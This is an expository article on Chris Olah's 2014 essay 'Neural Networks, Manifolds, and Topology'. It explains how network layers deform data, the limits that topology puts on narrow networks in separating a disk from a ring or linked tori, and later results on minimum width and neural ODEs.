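# "Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology": Chris Olah's 2014 essay

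## The essay and its picture of a layer

Chris Olah's *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014) is an essay about how neural networks classify data. Olah, a machine-learning researcher who later became known for studying the inner workings of neural networks, posted it on a personal blog on 6 April 2014. Olah pictures each step of a network as a deformation of space and applies topology, the mathematical study of the properties a shape keeps when it is stretched or bent.

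A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each thing the photograph might show. It does this in a series of simple steps, which a training procedure tunes on labelled examples. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) reports that a network by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues cut the error rate on ImageNet, a test of image recognition with a thousand categories, from 26.1% to 15.3%. That was two years before the essay, and Olah dates the excitement about deep networks from that result. But he writes that people find it hard to tell what such a network is doing, or what went wrong when one fails.

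Olah studied networks small enough that a drawing can show everything they do. In a follow-up post, *Visualizing Representations* (2015), Olah wrote that when we have a question about such a network, "we can just look," but conceded that real networks are usually not small. Applying lessons from pictures of small networks to larger ones therefore requires an argument, and Olah looked to topology for it. The boldest resulting claim is that a network with only two units in each layer cannot separate a disk from a ring around it, however many layers it has.

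Olah described the work as a "developing research project" and an experiment in doing research openly, and invited readers to comment inline or send corrections through GitHub. He thanked Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and co-author of the review just mentioned; Michael Nielsen, who wrote the textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*; Dario Amodei, later chief executive of the AI company Anthropic; and Eliana Lorch, Jacob Steinhardt and Tamsyn Waterhouse.

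### Two curves in a plane

The first dataset consists of two curves on a plane. The network takes a point's two coordinates and predicts which curve the point belongs to.

The simplest possible network has an input and an output, with no layers between them. Its output unit computes a weighted sum of the two coordinates, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c, and classifies each point by the sign of the sum. The sum is zero along a straight line, so this network can only divide the plane with a line. The two curves bend so that any line leaves some points on the wrong side.

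The essay then adds a hidden layer between input and output. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation function, to each resulting number. Each output number comes from one unit, or "neuron", and the number of units is the layer's width. A layer of width two maps each point in the plane to a new position in a plane. Plotting every data point at its new position gives a second picture of the dataset, which Olah calls a representation. In this picture, the curves have moved so that they are linearly separable, meaning a straight line can divide them.

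The same decision boundary is straight after the hidden layer but curved in the original plane. The hidden layer moves a point x to h = tanh(Wx + b), where tanh is the activation function. The output unit's boundary is the line w·h + c = 0 among the new positions. The points in the original plane that land on this line satisfy w·tanh(Wx + b) + c = 0, which describes a curve. We can describe the network as bending its boundary to fit the data, or as bending the data to fit a straight boundary. Olah prefers the second description because it extends to any number of layers. Each layer transforms the data, and only the last step has to separate it with a line (or, in more dimensions, a plane or hyperplane).

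### One layer, step by step

A series of before-and-after pictures doesn't show how the points move from one to the next, so Olah animates a single layer, tanh(Wx + b), in three stages.

Multiplication by W comes first. It can rotate, stretch, shear or mirror the plane about its origin, but straight lines stay straight and parallel lines stay parallel. Adding b then slides the whole plane without changing any shape in it. Last comes tanh, applied to each coordinate separately:

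tanh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ).

Tanh hardly changes numbers near zero and squeezes large ones towards 1 or −1, so the infinite plane ends up inside a square that runs from −1 to 1 each way. For example, the points (3, 0.1) and (5, 0.1) are two units apart. Tanh moves them to about (0.9951, 0.0997) and (0.9999, 0.0997), which are less than 0.005 apart but still distinct.

All the bending happens in this last stage. Tanh acts on each coordinate separately, so lines parallel to an axis stay straight, while slanted lines generally curve. Training adjusts W, which determines which directions in the data lie along the axes, and b, which determines which part of the data falls in the nearly linear middle of tanh and which part is squashed against the edge.

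The network computes only the final positions. Olah adds the motion in between for the viewer, but later in the essay also uses it mathematically, as a procedure for untangling linked curves. Olah notes that other standard layers behave in much the same way, since they also combine a linear map and a shift with a monotonic activation function.

### Two pairs of spirals

Stacking layers lets the small deformations add up. Olah trained a network with four hidden layers on two slightly entangled spirals, and by the final representation a line divides them. Another network, also with several layers, fails on more tightly entangled spirals. Olah notes that these tasks are only somewhat challenging, and only because the networks are so narrow. With wider ones, "all this would be quite easy."

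Two spirals can be separated topologically, since one could uncoil them within the plane without one arm crossing the other. The second network failed because training did not find a way to do this with the moves its layers allow. In the conclusion, Olah lists spirals as a case where separation is technically possible but can be very hard to achieve.

Hauser and Ray, in *Principles of Riemannian Geometry in Neural Networks* (2017), later repeated the exercise with a different spiral. They used layers of two tanh units and drew the data after each of ten layers. Both a standard network and a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, reached an error rate of zero. The standard network moved the data in sharp, unintuitive jumps from layer to layer, while the residual network moved it smoothly. Two units per layer can therefore be enough for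 a spiral, although this does not show whether better training would have separated Olah's harder pair. Hauser and Ray attribute the difficulty to the limited range of transformations a tanh layer can make. The spirals would be very easy to separate in polar coordinates, which give a point's distance from the centre and its angle, but a tanh layer cannot switch to them directly. They agree with Olah that extra dimensions make the job easier.

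### Why such a layer cannot tear or fold

In the animation, space stretches and squashes but never rips, and no two points ever merge. Olah formalizes this in a theorem that a layer with N inputs and N outputs is a homeomorphism if its weight matrix W is non-singular, meaning its determinant is not zero. A homeomorphism is a one-to-one map that is continuous in both directions, so nearby points stay nearby whether the map is run forwards or backwards. Such a map can distort a shape severely, but it cannot change whether the shape is in one piece or has a hole.

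The proof follows the three stages of the layer. If the determinant of W is not zero, W has an inverse, which is also linear, and linear maps are continuous; so multiplication by W is a homeomorphism. Adding b is one too, because subtracting b undoes it. Finally, tanh is continuous and always increasing, so different inputs give different outputs and a continuous inverse exists. Applying it to every coordinate keeps these properties. One can even write the way back explicitly. If y is the output, the input was

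x = W⁻¹(artanh(y) − b),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. A chain of homeomorphisms is again a homeomorphism, so the result holds for any number of such layers.

Olah warns that the domain and range need care. The outputs of tanh fill only the open interval from −1 to 1, so the layer maps all of N-dimensional space one-to-one onto the inside of a cube, and its inverse is defined only there. This doesn't affect the argument, because the next layer receives only points from inside the cube.

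The choice of activation function matters more. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), qualify because, like tanh, they rise everywhere. ReLU, which is max(0, z), does not qualify because it is flat for negative inputs. It sends both −1 and −5 to 0, so the original value cannot be recovered, and a ReLU layer can collapse a whole region of the plane onto a line or a single point. ReLU still fits the animation, since it never changes direction. Olah notes the exception only with the words "but not ReLU", though it was already a large one. A year later, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning for *Nature*, called ReLU the most popular activation function at the time and wrote that it typically learns much faster than tanh or the sigmoid in networks with many layers. Taken literally, the theorem left out the networks behind much of the excitement that Olah set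 out to explain. The condition of equal width excludes more networks, since practical ones often change width from one layer to the next.

### The manifold hypothesis

Olah asks whether what he shows with toy examples like curves and spirals matters for photographs. He connects the two through manifolds, which are shapes that look like ordinary flat space up close. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold because any short piece of it resembles a piece of a line. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional manifold. Formally, every point of a d-dimensional manifold has a neighbourhood homeomorphic to a piece of flat d-dimensional space.

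According to the manifold hypothesis, natural data form manifolds of much lower dimension than the space they are recorded in. For example, a 120 by 120 pixel greyscale image is a point in a 14,400-dimensional space. Almost every point in that space is visual noise, and recognisable pictures occupy only a thin part of it. Olah argues that if the hypothesis holds, a classifier's task is to separate "a bunch of tangled manifolds".

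Olah gives two reasons to believe the manifold hypothesis, both in footnotes. The first is theoretical. If an object in an image continuously moves, grows or changes lighting, the image traces a continuous curve through the space of images. The second is a finding by the Stanford University mathematician Gunnar Carlsson and colleagues about three-by-three-pixel patches of photographs, each of which is a point in nine dimensions. The data leave out patches of nearly uniform grey, which would otherwise dominate the statistics. *From Loops to Klein Bottles*, an article on the forum LessWrong, recounts that the densest part of the remaining data lies close to a Klein bottle. *The squint method of data analysis*, in Science News, describes a Klein bottle as a two-dimensional surface with no edges, no inside and no outside.

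Neither reason fully supports the hypothesis. Continuous changes show that curves run through each image, not that all images of dogs form a single surface. The Klein bottle result covers only nine-pixel patches, and only the densest part of that data. Bengio and colleagues had already stated the idea more loosely. They expect data to concentrate *near* a manifold, with the probability falling off sharply away from it, and they allow for several disconnected pieces of different dimensions. This looser wording matters for a topological argument because a theorem about shapes with exact boundaries applies less cleanly to data that thins out gradually. Bengio and colleagues also had evidence from trained networks. Salah Rifai and colleagues had found that a network's representation of an input was most sensitive to small changes in relatively few directions. For images of digits, these changes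 looked like small shifts and rotations, much as Olah's first reason would suggest.

### Before and after the essay

Neuroscientists had described recognition in nearly these terms seven years earlier. *Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) starts from the roughly one million nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye, so one glimpse of a face is a point in a space of about a million dimensions. As the face turns or moves nearer, the point travels over a curved surface called the object's manifold. The manifolds of two faces, "Joe" and "Sam", are like two sheets of paper crumpled together. They do not intersect, so the information needed to tell the faces apart is present, but no plane can separate them.

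On this account, the visual system re-represents the image in stages until a plane can separate the categories of object. The evidence came from recordings in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, the last of those stages. Linear classifiers could identify an object's category from about 200 neurons there, despite changes in position and size, and more elaborate classifiers did not do substantially better. The same linear classifiers failed on an equally large simulated population of neurons from an early visual area. DiCarlo and Cox said they did not know how the brain does the untangling. They suggested, among other possibilities, that it first spreads the data into a much larger space, since the first visual area of the cortex has about a hundred times as many neurons as the eye's output. Olah gives essentially the same advice in his remark about wider networks.

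Olah does not mention the neuroscience paper, and the two lines of work seem to have developed in parallel rather than one from the other. *Toward a computational theory of manifold untangling* (2023) traces the problem to DiCarlo and Cox, and *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (2020) notes that the same intuition underlies studies of both brains and artificial networks. The review by Bengio and colleagues, which was certainly part of Olah's surroundings, uses the similar word "disentangling" in a different sense, to mean separating the factors behind an image, such as who is in it, what they are doing and how they stand relative to the camera. But its working assumptions include the idea that different classes lie on separate manifolds, which Olah's argument requires.

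Olah recommends a browser demonstration that lets readers explore such pictures themselves. Andrej Karpathy, then at Stanford, built it on ConvNetJS, a neural-network library. A visitor clicks to place red and green points, a small network trains on them continuously, and a panel shows how a chosen layer transforms the points and a grid. The panel can plot only two neurons at a time, with a button to cycle through the rest, which illustrates why Olah kept to narrow layers.

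The picture soon spread more widely than the theorem. The first figure of the *Nature* review by LeCun and colleagues, published on 28 May 2015, shows a network with two inputs and two hidden units warping a grid until a red and a blue curve become linearly separable. The caption credits "C. Olah" and gives the blog's address but doesn't name the essay. The main text also describes hidden layers as distorting the input until a linear boundary can separate the classes. Smilkov and Carter made TensorFlow's *Tinker With a Neural Network Right Here in Your Browser*, a widely used teaching page. They name Karpathy's demo and Olah's articles as the most notable of the earlier work they continued.

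Fewer researchers took up the mathematics. Hauser and Ray credit Olah and the *Nature* review for the view of layers as successive warpings, and call the geometric perspective a minority one. Hajij and Istvan, in *A Topological Framework for Deep Learning* (2020), say the "earliest hints" of their approach that they know of came from Olah's blog. They prove that for any two closed classes that share no points, however knotted the data, there is a continuous function that equals 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Since networks of unrestricted size can approximate any continuous function, tangled data can prevent a network from separating the classes only when its architecture is limited, for example by a cap on width. In 2025 Olah commented on another post that built on the essay, *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology*. By then he had made little progress with the topological approach.

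## A disk inside a ring

The central claim of *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* is about two classes of points in the plane. Class A is the disk of points less than 1/3 from the origin, and class B is the ring of points between 2/3 and 1 from it. A circle of radius 1/2 separates the classes, but Olah claims that no network can classify them without a layer of at least three units, however many layers it has.

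### Why two units are not enough

The last step of a network can only separate A and B with a line, so the claim depends on whether layers of two tanh units can move them to opposite sides of a line.

Suppose first that every weight matrix is invertible. Then each layer is a homeomorphism, and so is their composition. Take a circle within the ring, say of radius 0.8. The layers turn it into another closed curve, and A stays inside. Pick any point p of the transformed disk and draw a straight line through it. The inside of the curve is bounded, so the line must cross the curve on both sides of p, which puts p between two points of B. A half-plane that contains two points also contains the segment between them, so any half-plane that contains the whole curve also contains p. Therefore no line can separate A from B.

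The other possibility is that some layer has a singular matrix. Such a matrix flattens the plane onto a line or a single point, so it collapses every line in some direction to one point. B still surrounds A in the input to the first such layer. The line through p in that direction therefore meets the curve, so the layer sends p and some point of B to the same place, and no later layer can separate them. A layer with only one unit fails for the same reason.

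### What a third unit adds

With a third unit, Olah writes, the problem becomes trivial. It is easy to check this by choosing the weights by hand. Take three directions 120 degrees apart, given by vectors u₁, u₂ and u₃ of length one, and let each unit compute

hₖ = σ(20(uₖ·x − 1/3)),

where σ is the sigmoid. The unit's output is near 0 until x has gone a distance of 1/3 in direction uₖ, and then climbs quickly towards 1. The lines where the three units switch form a triangle. The disk just fits inside it, and its corners just reach the inner edge of the ring.

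| Point | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the disk | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Edge of the disk, in direction u₁ | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| Inner edge of the ring, in direction u₁ | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.999 |
| Inner edge of the ring, 48 degrees from u₁ towards u₂ | 0.905 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.978 |
| Inner edge of the ring, halfway between u₁ and u₂ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

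The sum is at most about 0.5 on the disk and at least 0.97 on the ring, so an output unit with a threshold of 0.75 classifies every point correctly. In the three-dimensional space of h₁, h₂ and h₃, that threshold is a flat plane. The layer bends the sheet of data so that the disk sits near one corner of a cube, and the plane cuts off that corner. Two hidden units cannot do this, because two straight lines cannot enclose the disk.

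Olah also gives a one-dimensional version. Class A is the interval from −1/3 to 1/3, and class B consists of the two intervals from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. As x increases, the output of a network with one unit per layer always rises, always falls or stays constant, so a single threshold cannot separate A from B. Two units can separate them if one switches on at x = −1/2 and the other at x = 1/2. Moving from left to right, their outputs go from about (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1), and only A has the first unit on and the second off. With the same slope of 20, h₁ − h₂ is above 0.96 throughout A and below 0.04 throughout B. The outputs form a curve in the plane, and a straight line can separate the bend, which contains A, from the two ends, which contain B.

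### Closing the gap for ReLU

The essay's proof does not cover ReLU, which can collapse part of the plane even when the weight matrix is invertible. Perhaps a sequence of such collapses could separate the disk from the ring.

Hanin and Sellke (2017), in *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width*, proved that ReLU networks with n inputs need layers of width n + 1 to approximate every continuous function, whatever their depth. Their example of a function that narrower networks cannot approximate is the squared distance from a point, which closely resembles Olah's dataset.

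The argument carries over to the disk and ring if the weight matrices are invertible, which a tiny change in the weights can always ensure. The inputs for which every unit is on form a convex region, where the output is a weighted sum of the input coordinates plus a constant. From any other input, where some unit is off, a path leads arbitrarily far away without the output changing. If the network separated A from B, its decision boundary would contain a loop around A in the empty band. If some unit were off at a point on that loop, a path of constant output would lead from there out through the ring, where the output would have to differ. If every unit were on all along the loop, then by convexity every unit would be on inside it too. But a weighted sum that has one value all around a loop has that value everywhere inside, so the network could not separate A from B.

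Johnson (2018), in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators*, proved a more general theorem that covers tanh, the sigmoid and ReLU. For two or more inputs, networks with layers no wider than the input cannot approximate any function that has a level set with a bounded piece, such as a closed loop. A level set is the set of all inputs that give one particular output, and a decision boundary is an example.

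Johnson first replaces the activation function with a nearly identical one-to-one function. For ReLU, this means tilting the flat half very slightly so that the function always rises. He also slightly changes any singular weight matrix to make it invertible. The altered network is a one-to-one map followed by a weighted sum, and each of its level sets comes from slicing the image of that map with a line or plane. The slice extends to the edge of the image, so the level set extends to infinity. Last, in the most technical step, Johnson shows that this property still holds in the limit as the alterations shrink to zero. A perfect classifier for the disk and ring would need a closed boundary around the disk, which the theorem rules out. Johnson's paper does not cite Olah.

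He tested the theorem in the TensorFlow playground, a teaching page that grew partly out of Olah's pictures, on a cluster of points with a ring around it. A network with six layers of two units, the most layers the page allows, produced a boundary that ran off the edge of the picture. The extra layers let the boundary curve around the cluster, leaving only a narrow neck, but it could not close. A single layer of three units learned a closed boundary, a triangle with rounded corners much like the one above.

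In *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018), Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder proved that when no layer is wider than the input, every connected piece of a decision region is unbounded. They then ran a larger test, training ReLU networks to separate one sphere from another surrounding it in 2, 3, 8 and 20 dimensions, with 1, 2 or 10 layers and 100 runs per setting. Networks as wide as the input never reached 100% accuracy on the test points. One more unit per layer makes a solution possible, and some of these wider networks did reach 100%, but in some of the 8- and 20-dimensional settings no run reached it.

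### How good is 80%?

Olah trained a network with one hidden layer of two units on the disk and ring. The animation shows it failing to separate the two classes and settling in a poor local minimum, a set of weights that no small change improves. It still classifies 80% of the points correctly, though a network this narrow cannot classify them all.

The 80% figure is hard to judge because Olah does not give the proportions of the two classes. The disk has area π/9 and the ring 5π/9. If the points were spread evenly by area, five in six would belong to B, and a program that always answered "B" would score 83%. An 80% score would be a real achievement if the classes were equally large, because the same program would then score only 50%.

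Two units could also mark out a vertical strip just wide enough to hold the disk, with everything in the strip classified as A. This gets all of A right and about 74% of B, since the strip also crosses the top and bottom of the ring. The total accuracy is 87% if the classes are equal in size and 78% if the points are spread evenly by area. So 80% is about what one would expect from a network using this crude strategy, and it is little evidence of what deeper networks of the same width can reach.

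### Stretching instead of separating

Olah suspected these networks could do much better. In a section called "The Easy Way Out", he describes a network that pulls the classes apart and stretches the tangled part as thin as possible. The topology is still wrong, but few data points lie in the thin part, so he thought this should give arbitrarily good accuracy.

Cai (2022), in *Achieve the Minimum Width of Neural Networks for Universal Approximation*, proved a result that confirms this for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number instead of setting them to zero. Because leaky ReLU always increases, the essay's proof applies to it, so no leaky-ReLU network of width two can separate the disk from the ring perfectly. But Cai showed that for any task with two inputs and one output, such networks can make the *average* error as small as desired if they are deep enough.

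The two results are compatible because they measure error differently. Let the target be −1 on the disk and +1 on the ring. Johnson's theorem concerns the worst error at any point, and some point must always be badly wrong. Cai's concerns an average over all points, such as the mean squared error. A point on the wrong side of zero has a squared error of at least 1, so a mean squared error of 0.01 means at most 1% of the area is misclassified. One can picture a network that opens a narrow channel through the ring and draws the disk out through it. It misclassifies the points in the channel, but the channel can always be made narrower.

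*Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) extended the average-error result to tanh and the sigmoid, the activation functions in Olah's examples. The minimum width for two inputs and one output is again two. Networks with the kind of layer Olah used can therefore do the task the essay calls impossible, separating the disk from the ring at width two, to any accuracy short of 100%.

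Even 100% accuracy is possible on a finite set of points. Hernández and Zuazua (2024), in *Constructive Universal Approximation and Finite Sample Memorization by Narrow Deep ReLU Networks*, constructed a ReLU network of width two that correctly classifies any N distinct points in M classes, using 2N + 4M − 1 layers. It projects the points onto a line so that no two coincide, then uses the flat part of ReLU to merge points of the same class step by step. For 3,000 points from the disk and ring, the formula gives 6,007 layers. This worst-case construction is impractical for recognising a ring, but it shows that the obstacle lies in the continuous shapes and not in any finite sample of them. It is also consistent with the results of Beise and colleagues on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where networks much narrower than the input still classified every training image correctly.

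Olah nevertheless wrote of this kind of "cheating" that "it's hard to imagine that it won't be a dead end". Training already tends to get stuck in local minima, he argued, and an architecture that cannot truly solve the problem seems likely to make that worse. He expected the stretching to produce very steep changes in the output, and pointed to the finding by Christian Szegedy and colleagues that slight alterations to an image can make a good classifier fail. To counter this, he suggested contractive penalties, which are applied during training to limit how sharply a network's output responds to small changes in its input.

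The approximation theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they don't refute this worry, because they don't show that training will find those weights or that the trained network will behave well between the training points. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein, 2018) gives evidence of a problem in a related case, where one class consists of separate pieces. Networks that were too narrow joined the pieces with a path along which they gave confident wrong answers, and an attacker could exploit this. The channel through Olah's ring would be a similar weakness.

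### Moving points along a vector field

Olah's doubts extended to the standard layer itself. Even with weights set by hand, he thought, it would be hard to express the deformations one wants in a compact way. He proposed a layer that learns a vector field, an arrow at every point of the space, and moves the data along the arrows. His example has two arrows, v₀ and v₁:

F(x) = (v₀f₀(x) + v₁f₁(x)) / (1 + f₀(x) + f₁(x)).

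The functions f₀ and f₁ are Gaussians, bell-shaped functions that are largest at an anchor point and fade with distance. If f₀ peaks at 1 and the other anchor is far away, the arrow at the first anchor is v₀/2. A point far from both anchors hardly moves. A few training examples would serve as anchors, and training would adjust the arrows. One such layer could push a single region of the data aside and leave the rest in place, which a tanh layer cannot easily do. Olah reports no experiments with this kind of layer.

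Four years later, Chen and colleagues introduced neural ordinary differential equations, or neural ODEs, which also learn a field and move points along it. A point starts at h(0) = x and follows

dh/dt = f(h(t), t)

until a fixed time T, when its position becomes the representation. A neural network computes the velocity f, and a numerical solver traces the path in small steps. Olah's field is a fixed formula with a few anchors, meant for use between ordinary layers, whereas a neural ODE can have any network as its field and the field can change with time. The resemblance is close, but there is no sign that one led to the other. Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019), in *Augmented Neural ODEs*, trace the method to residual networks and do not cite Olah.

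They also proved that neural ODEs fail on this dataset. Two points that start apart and follow the same field can never meet, because only one path leads backwards in time from any meeting place. The flow is therefore a homeomorphism, and it cannot move a disk out of a ring around it, whatever the radii. Olah's layer would share this limit if it moved points continuously. If it moved them in one jump, their paths could cross, and a residual network with two units can solve the task by folding the plane.

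Dupont and colleagues trained neural ODEs on 1,000 points from a disk and 2,000 from a ring around it, and saw something like Olah's easy way out. The flow first pushed the disk against the ring and stretched it. Because the ring was only a set of separate points, the flow then broke through a gap between them. The model came to fit the data well, but the solver needed more and more steps to compute the contorted paths. When the researchers left slices of the disk and ring out of the training data, the flow did much worse on those slices than on the training points.

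They fixed this by adding dimensions. An augmented neural ODE appends one or more zeros to every input, so that a point (x₁, x₂) becomes (x₁, x₂, 0). The flow then lifts the disk out of the plane of the ring. The paths are nearly straight, the number of solver steps hardly grows during training, and the network also does well on the missing slices.

Adding dimensions also helped with images, where the extra dimensions were blank colour channels. With the number of weights held equal, test accuracy rose from 53.7% to 60.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and from 96.4% to 98.2% on MNIST. These 2019 results came from small models, with about 172,000 weights for CIFAR-10, and even the augmented version ran more slowly than a residual network. They also don't show that topology was the obstacle. Extra channels may simply make a flow easier to learn, and nobody had shown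 that one category of photograph surrounds another. Olah thought it unlikely that images of cats completely surround images of dogs.

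## Two linked rings

Olah considered other kinds of entanglement more plausible than one class surrounding another. The second example in *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* is a pair of tori, or doughnut-shaped rings, linked like a chain. Each ring is one class, and the input has three dimensions. Olah writes that the rings cannot be separated without a fourth dimension.

Adding a fourth dimension removes the obstacle. Because the rings do not touch, Hajij and Istvan's theorem guarantees a continuous function f that equals 0 on one ring and 1 on the other. Moving each point x to (x, f(x)) leaves the first ring at height 0 and lifts the second to height 1, so a hyperplane at height 1/2 separates them. The same lift works for any two closed, bounded classes that share no points, in any number of dimensions. ReLU networks with four units per layer can approximate f as closely as necessary,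 by Hanin and Sellke's theorem.

### Unlinks and isotopies

In knot theory, a link is a set of closed curves in three-dimensional space that do not touch. Olah calls a link an unlink if a continuous deformation can pull the curves apart. Knot theorists also require each curve of an unlink to be unknotted, but a classifier only has to separate the curves, so Olah's looser definition is more useful here.

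An ambient isotopy formalizes continuous deformation. It is a family of maps Fₜ that varies continuously as t goes from 0 to 1. F₀ leaves every point in place, F₁ carries the original shape onto the new one, and every Fₜ is a homeomorphism onto its range, so the curves never pass through each other or themselves.

Olah's second theorem is that an ambient isotopy connects a layer's input to its output if W is invertible, the layer has more than one unit, and we may reorder the units. This theorem concerns the motion between input and output, while his earlier one compares only the two endpoints.

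The matrix is the hardest part of the proof. Olah needs a path of matrices p(t) that starts at the identity matrix I, ends at W and stays invertible throughout, because a singular matrix would flatten space. A straight path can fail. For example, if W = −I, which is a half-turn of the plane, then (1 − t)I + tW collapses the plane to a point at t = 1/2. Turning the plane gradually through 180 degrees works. In general, a suitable path exists whenever the determinant of W is positive, because the matrices with positive determinant form a connected set. If the determinant is negative, the layer includes a reflection, and every path from the identity to W passes through determinant zero. Swapping two units makes the determinant positive and doesn't change what later layers can do.

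The other two stages are easier. The shift happens gradually as x + tb, and the activation as (1 − t)x + tσ(x) in each coordinate. Both x and σ(x) increase with x, so any mixture of them does too, and distinct points stay distinct.

If a network with three such units per layer separates a link, performing these motions in order moves the curves to opposite sides of a plane, which means the link was an unlink. Two rings joined like links in a chain are not an unlink, so no such network can separate them.

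### Are three units enough for every unlink?

Olah left the converse as a question: can a network with only three units per layer classify every unlink, at least in theory?

Hwang (2023), in *Minimum Width for Deep, Narrow MLP*, proved that leaky-ReLU networks of width d can approximate any diffeomorphism of d-dimensional space (a homeomorphism that is smooth in both directions) as closely as desired on a bounded region. Hwang built the diffeomorphism from steps that change one coordinate at a time, then approximated each step with a stack of layers. Li, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Width of Leaky-ReLU Neural Networks for Uniform Universal Approximation*, instead turned the diffeomorphism into a flow like that of a neural ODE and divided the flow into leaky-ReLU layers.

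Hwang does not discuss Olah's question, but the theorem implies that the answer is yes for leaky ReLU. If two smooth rings form an unlink, some diffeomorphism moves them to opposite sides of a plane, with a gap between each ring and the plane. A network that approximates this diffeomorphism with an error smaller than the gap also separates the rings.

This does not settle the case of tanh, which Olah used. Hwang's theorem allows one extra unit per layer for ReLU and two for tanh, and even linked rings are separable with four ReLU units per layer. Hwang also shows that leaky-ReLU layers can imitate any increasing activation function without extra width, but answering Olah's question would require showing that tanh layers can imitate leaky-ReLU layers without extra width. *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation* (Yang, Zhou and Zhou, 2025) extends one of Hwang's width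 bounds to the ReLU relatives ELU and SELU, but not to tanh. A later paper, Hwang's *Optimal Minimum Width for the Universal Approximation of Continuously Differentiable Functions*, uses control theory to show that deep narrow networks can approximate any diffeomorphism, and its results apply to a broad class of activation functions. If those results cover tanh without extra width, the answer is yes for Olah's layers too.

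Chu and Weinkove (2026) prove, in *The minimal width of neural networks and immersions of real projective space*, that ReLU networks need six units per layer to approximate every continuous function with three inputs and three outputs. This is the newest result on minimum width, but it concerns a stronger requirement than separating two classes. The obstacle is again topological. In the case of two inputs and two outputs, which Hwang had already solved, the hard function wraps a circle twice around itself. A three-unit network would have to do this with a closed curve that winds twice around a cylinder without crossing itself, and no such curve exists.

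### Knots, NP and 2n + 2 dimensions

Olah imagined programs that find ambient isotopies automatically and wondered whether neural networks could compete at this task. He wrote that determining whether knots are trivial "is NP", which "doesn't bode well for neural networks".

NP consists of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. It includes easy problems, so membership in NP does not show that a problem is hard. Lackenby (2016), in *The efficient certification of knottedness and Thurston norm*, proved that when a curve is knotted, there is also a proof of this that can be checked in polynomial time. If recognising the unknot were as hard as anything in NP, every problem in NP would have such proofs for its no answers, which most complexity theorists doubt.

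No one knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists. Lackenby (2026), in *Incompressible surfaces, hierarchies and unknot recognition*, considers the earlier algorithms unlikely to run in polynomial time and presents a new one that avoids their long searches. Typical cases may be much easier than the worst. Burton and Ozlen (2012), in *A fast branching algorithm for unknot recognition with experimental polynomial-time behaviour*, tested an algorithm on all 2,977 non-trivial prime knots with up to 12 crossings. Its running time grew polynomially, although in theory it can grow exponentially. The difficulty of deciding the question for every possible knot is also weak evidence of how hard it is to train a network to separate one particular dataset.

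Another aside holds up better. Olah wrote, citing Wikipedia, that all n-dimensional manifolds can be untangled in 2n + 2 dimensions. This works because a moving n-dimensional shape sweeps out n + 1 dimensions, and a small adjustment can make this sweep miss another n-dimensional shape if (n + 1) + n is less than the dimension of the space. So 2n + 2 dimensions are enough, which means four for curves. One dimension fewer can be too few. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, link two n-dimensional spheres in 2n + 1 dimensions, just as two circles can link in three.

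Olah also asked what limit applies if we know the dimension of the surrounding space instead of the manifold's. One extra dimension is enough to separate two classes, as the lift at the start of this section shows.

### The linking number

Olah's isotopy theorem leaves out ReLU and singular matrices. In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ren and Lim cover both with a single quantity, the linking number.

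To compute it, give each of two closed curves a direction and draw their shadows on a plane. Wherever one curve crosses the other, count +1 or −1 according to whether the upper strand must turn anticlockwise or clockwise to line up with the lower one. Half the total is the linking number. An equivalent formula, due to Gauss, is

link(X, Y) = (1/4π) ∮∮ (x − y)·(dx × dy) / |x − y|³,

where x runs around one curve and y around the other. It counts how many times the direction from y to x covers the whole sphere of directions. For the chain-like rings the result is 1 or −1, depending on the directions chosen. The linking number is always whole and varies continuously as the curves move, so it can change only when one curve passes through the other.

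If a plane separates two curves, their linking number is zero. Each curve can shrink to a point on its own side of the plane without meeting the other. The linking number doesn't change as they shrink, and it is zero for two separate points.

Ren and Lim then show that no layer of a width-three network with monotonic activations can bring the number from ±1 to zero while keeping the classes apart:

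- An invertible matrix and a shift preserve the linking number, except that a mirror reflection changes its sign.
- For an increasing or flat activation function, they use the same gradual move as Olah, (1 − t)x + tσ(x). Take a point from each curve. The two points differ in some coordinate, say with xᵢ < yᵢ. Since σ(xᵢ) is at most σ(yᵢ), the moving point that started lower stays strictly lower until t = 1. The curves can therefore meet only at the very end, and if they do, no later layer can tell the meeting points apart. A decreasing activation adds only a reflection.
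- A singular matrix flattens space along some direction v. If the flattened curves did not meet, one could slide one original curve along v as far as one liked without touching the other. That would separate them, so their linking number would have been zero.

The second step allows flat stretches in the activation function, so it covers ReLU. The theorem also holds in d dimensions for linked shapes whose dimensions add up to d − 1. The disk and ring are the case d = 2, where a point lies inside a circle.

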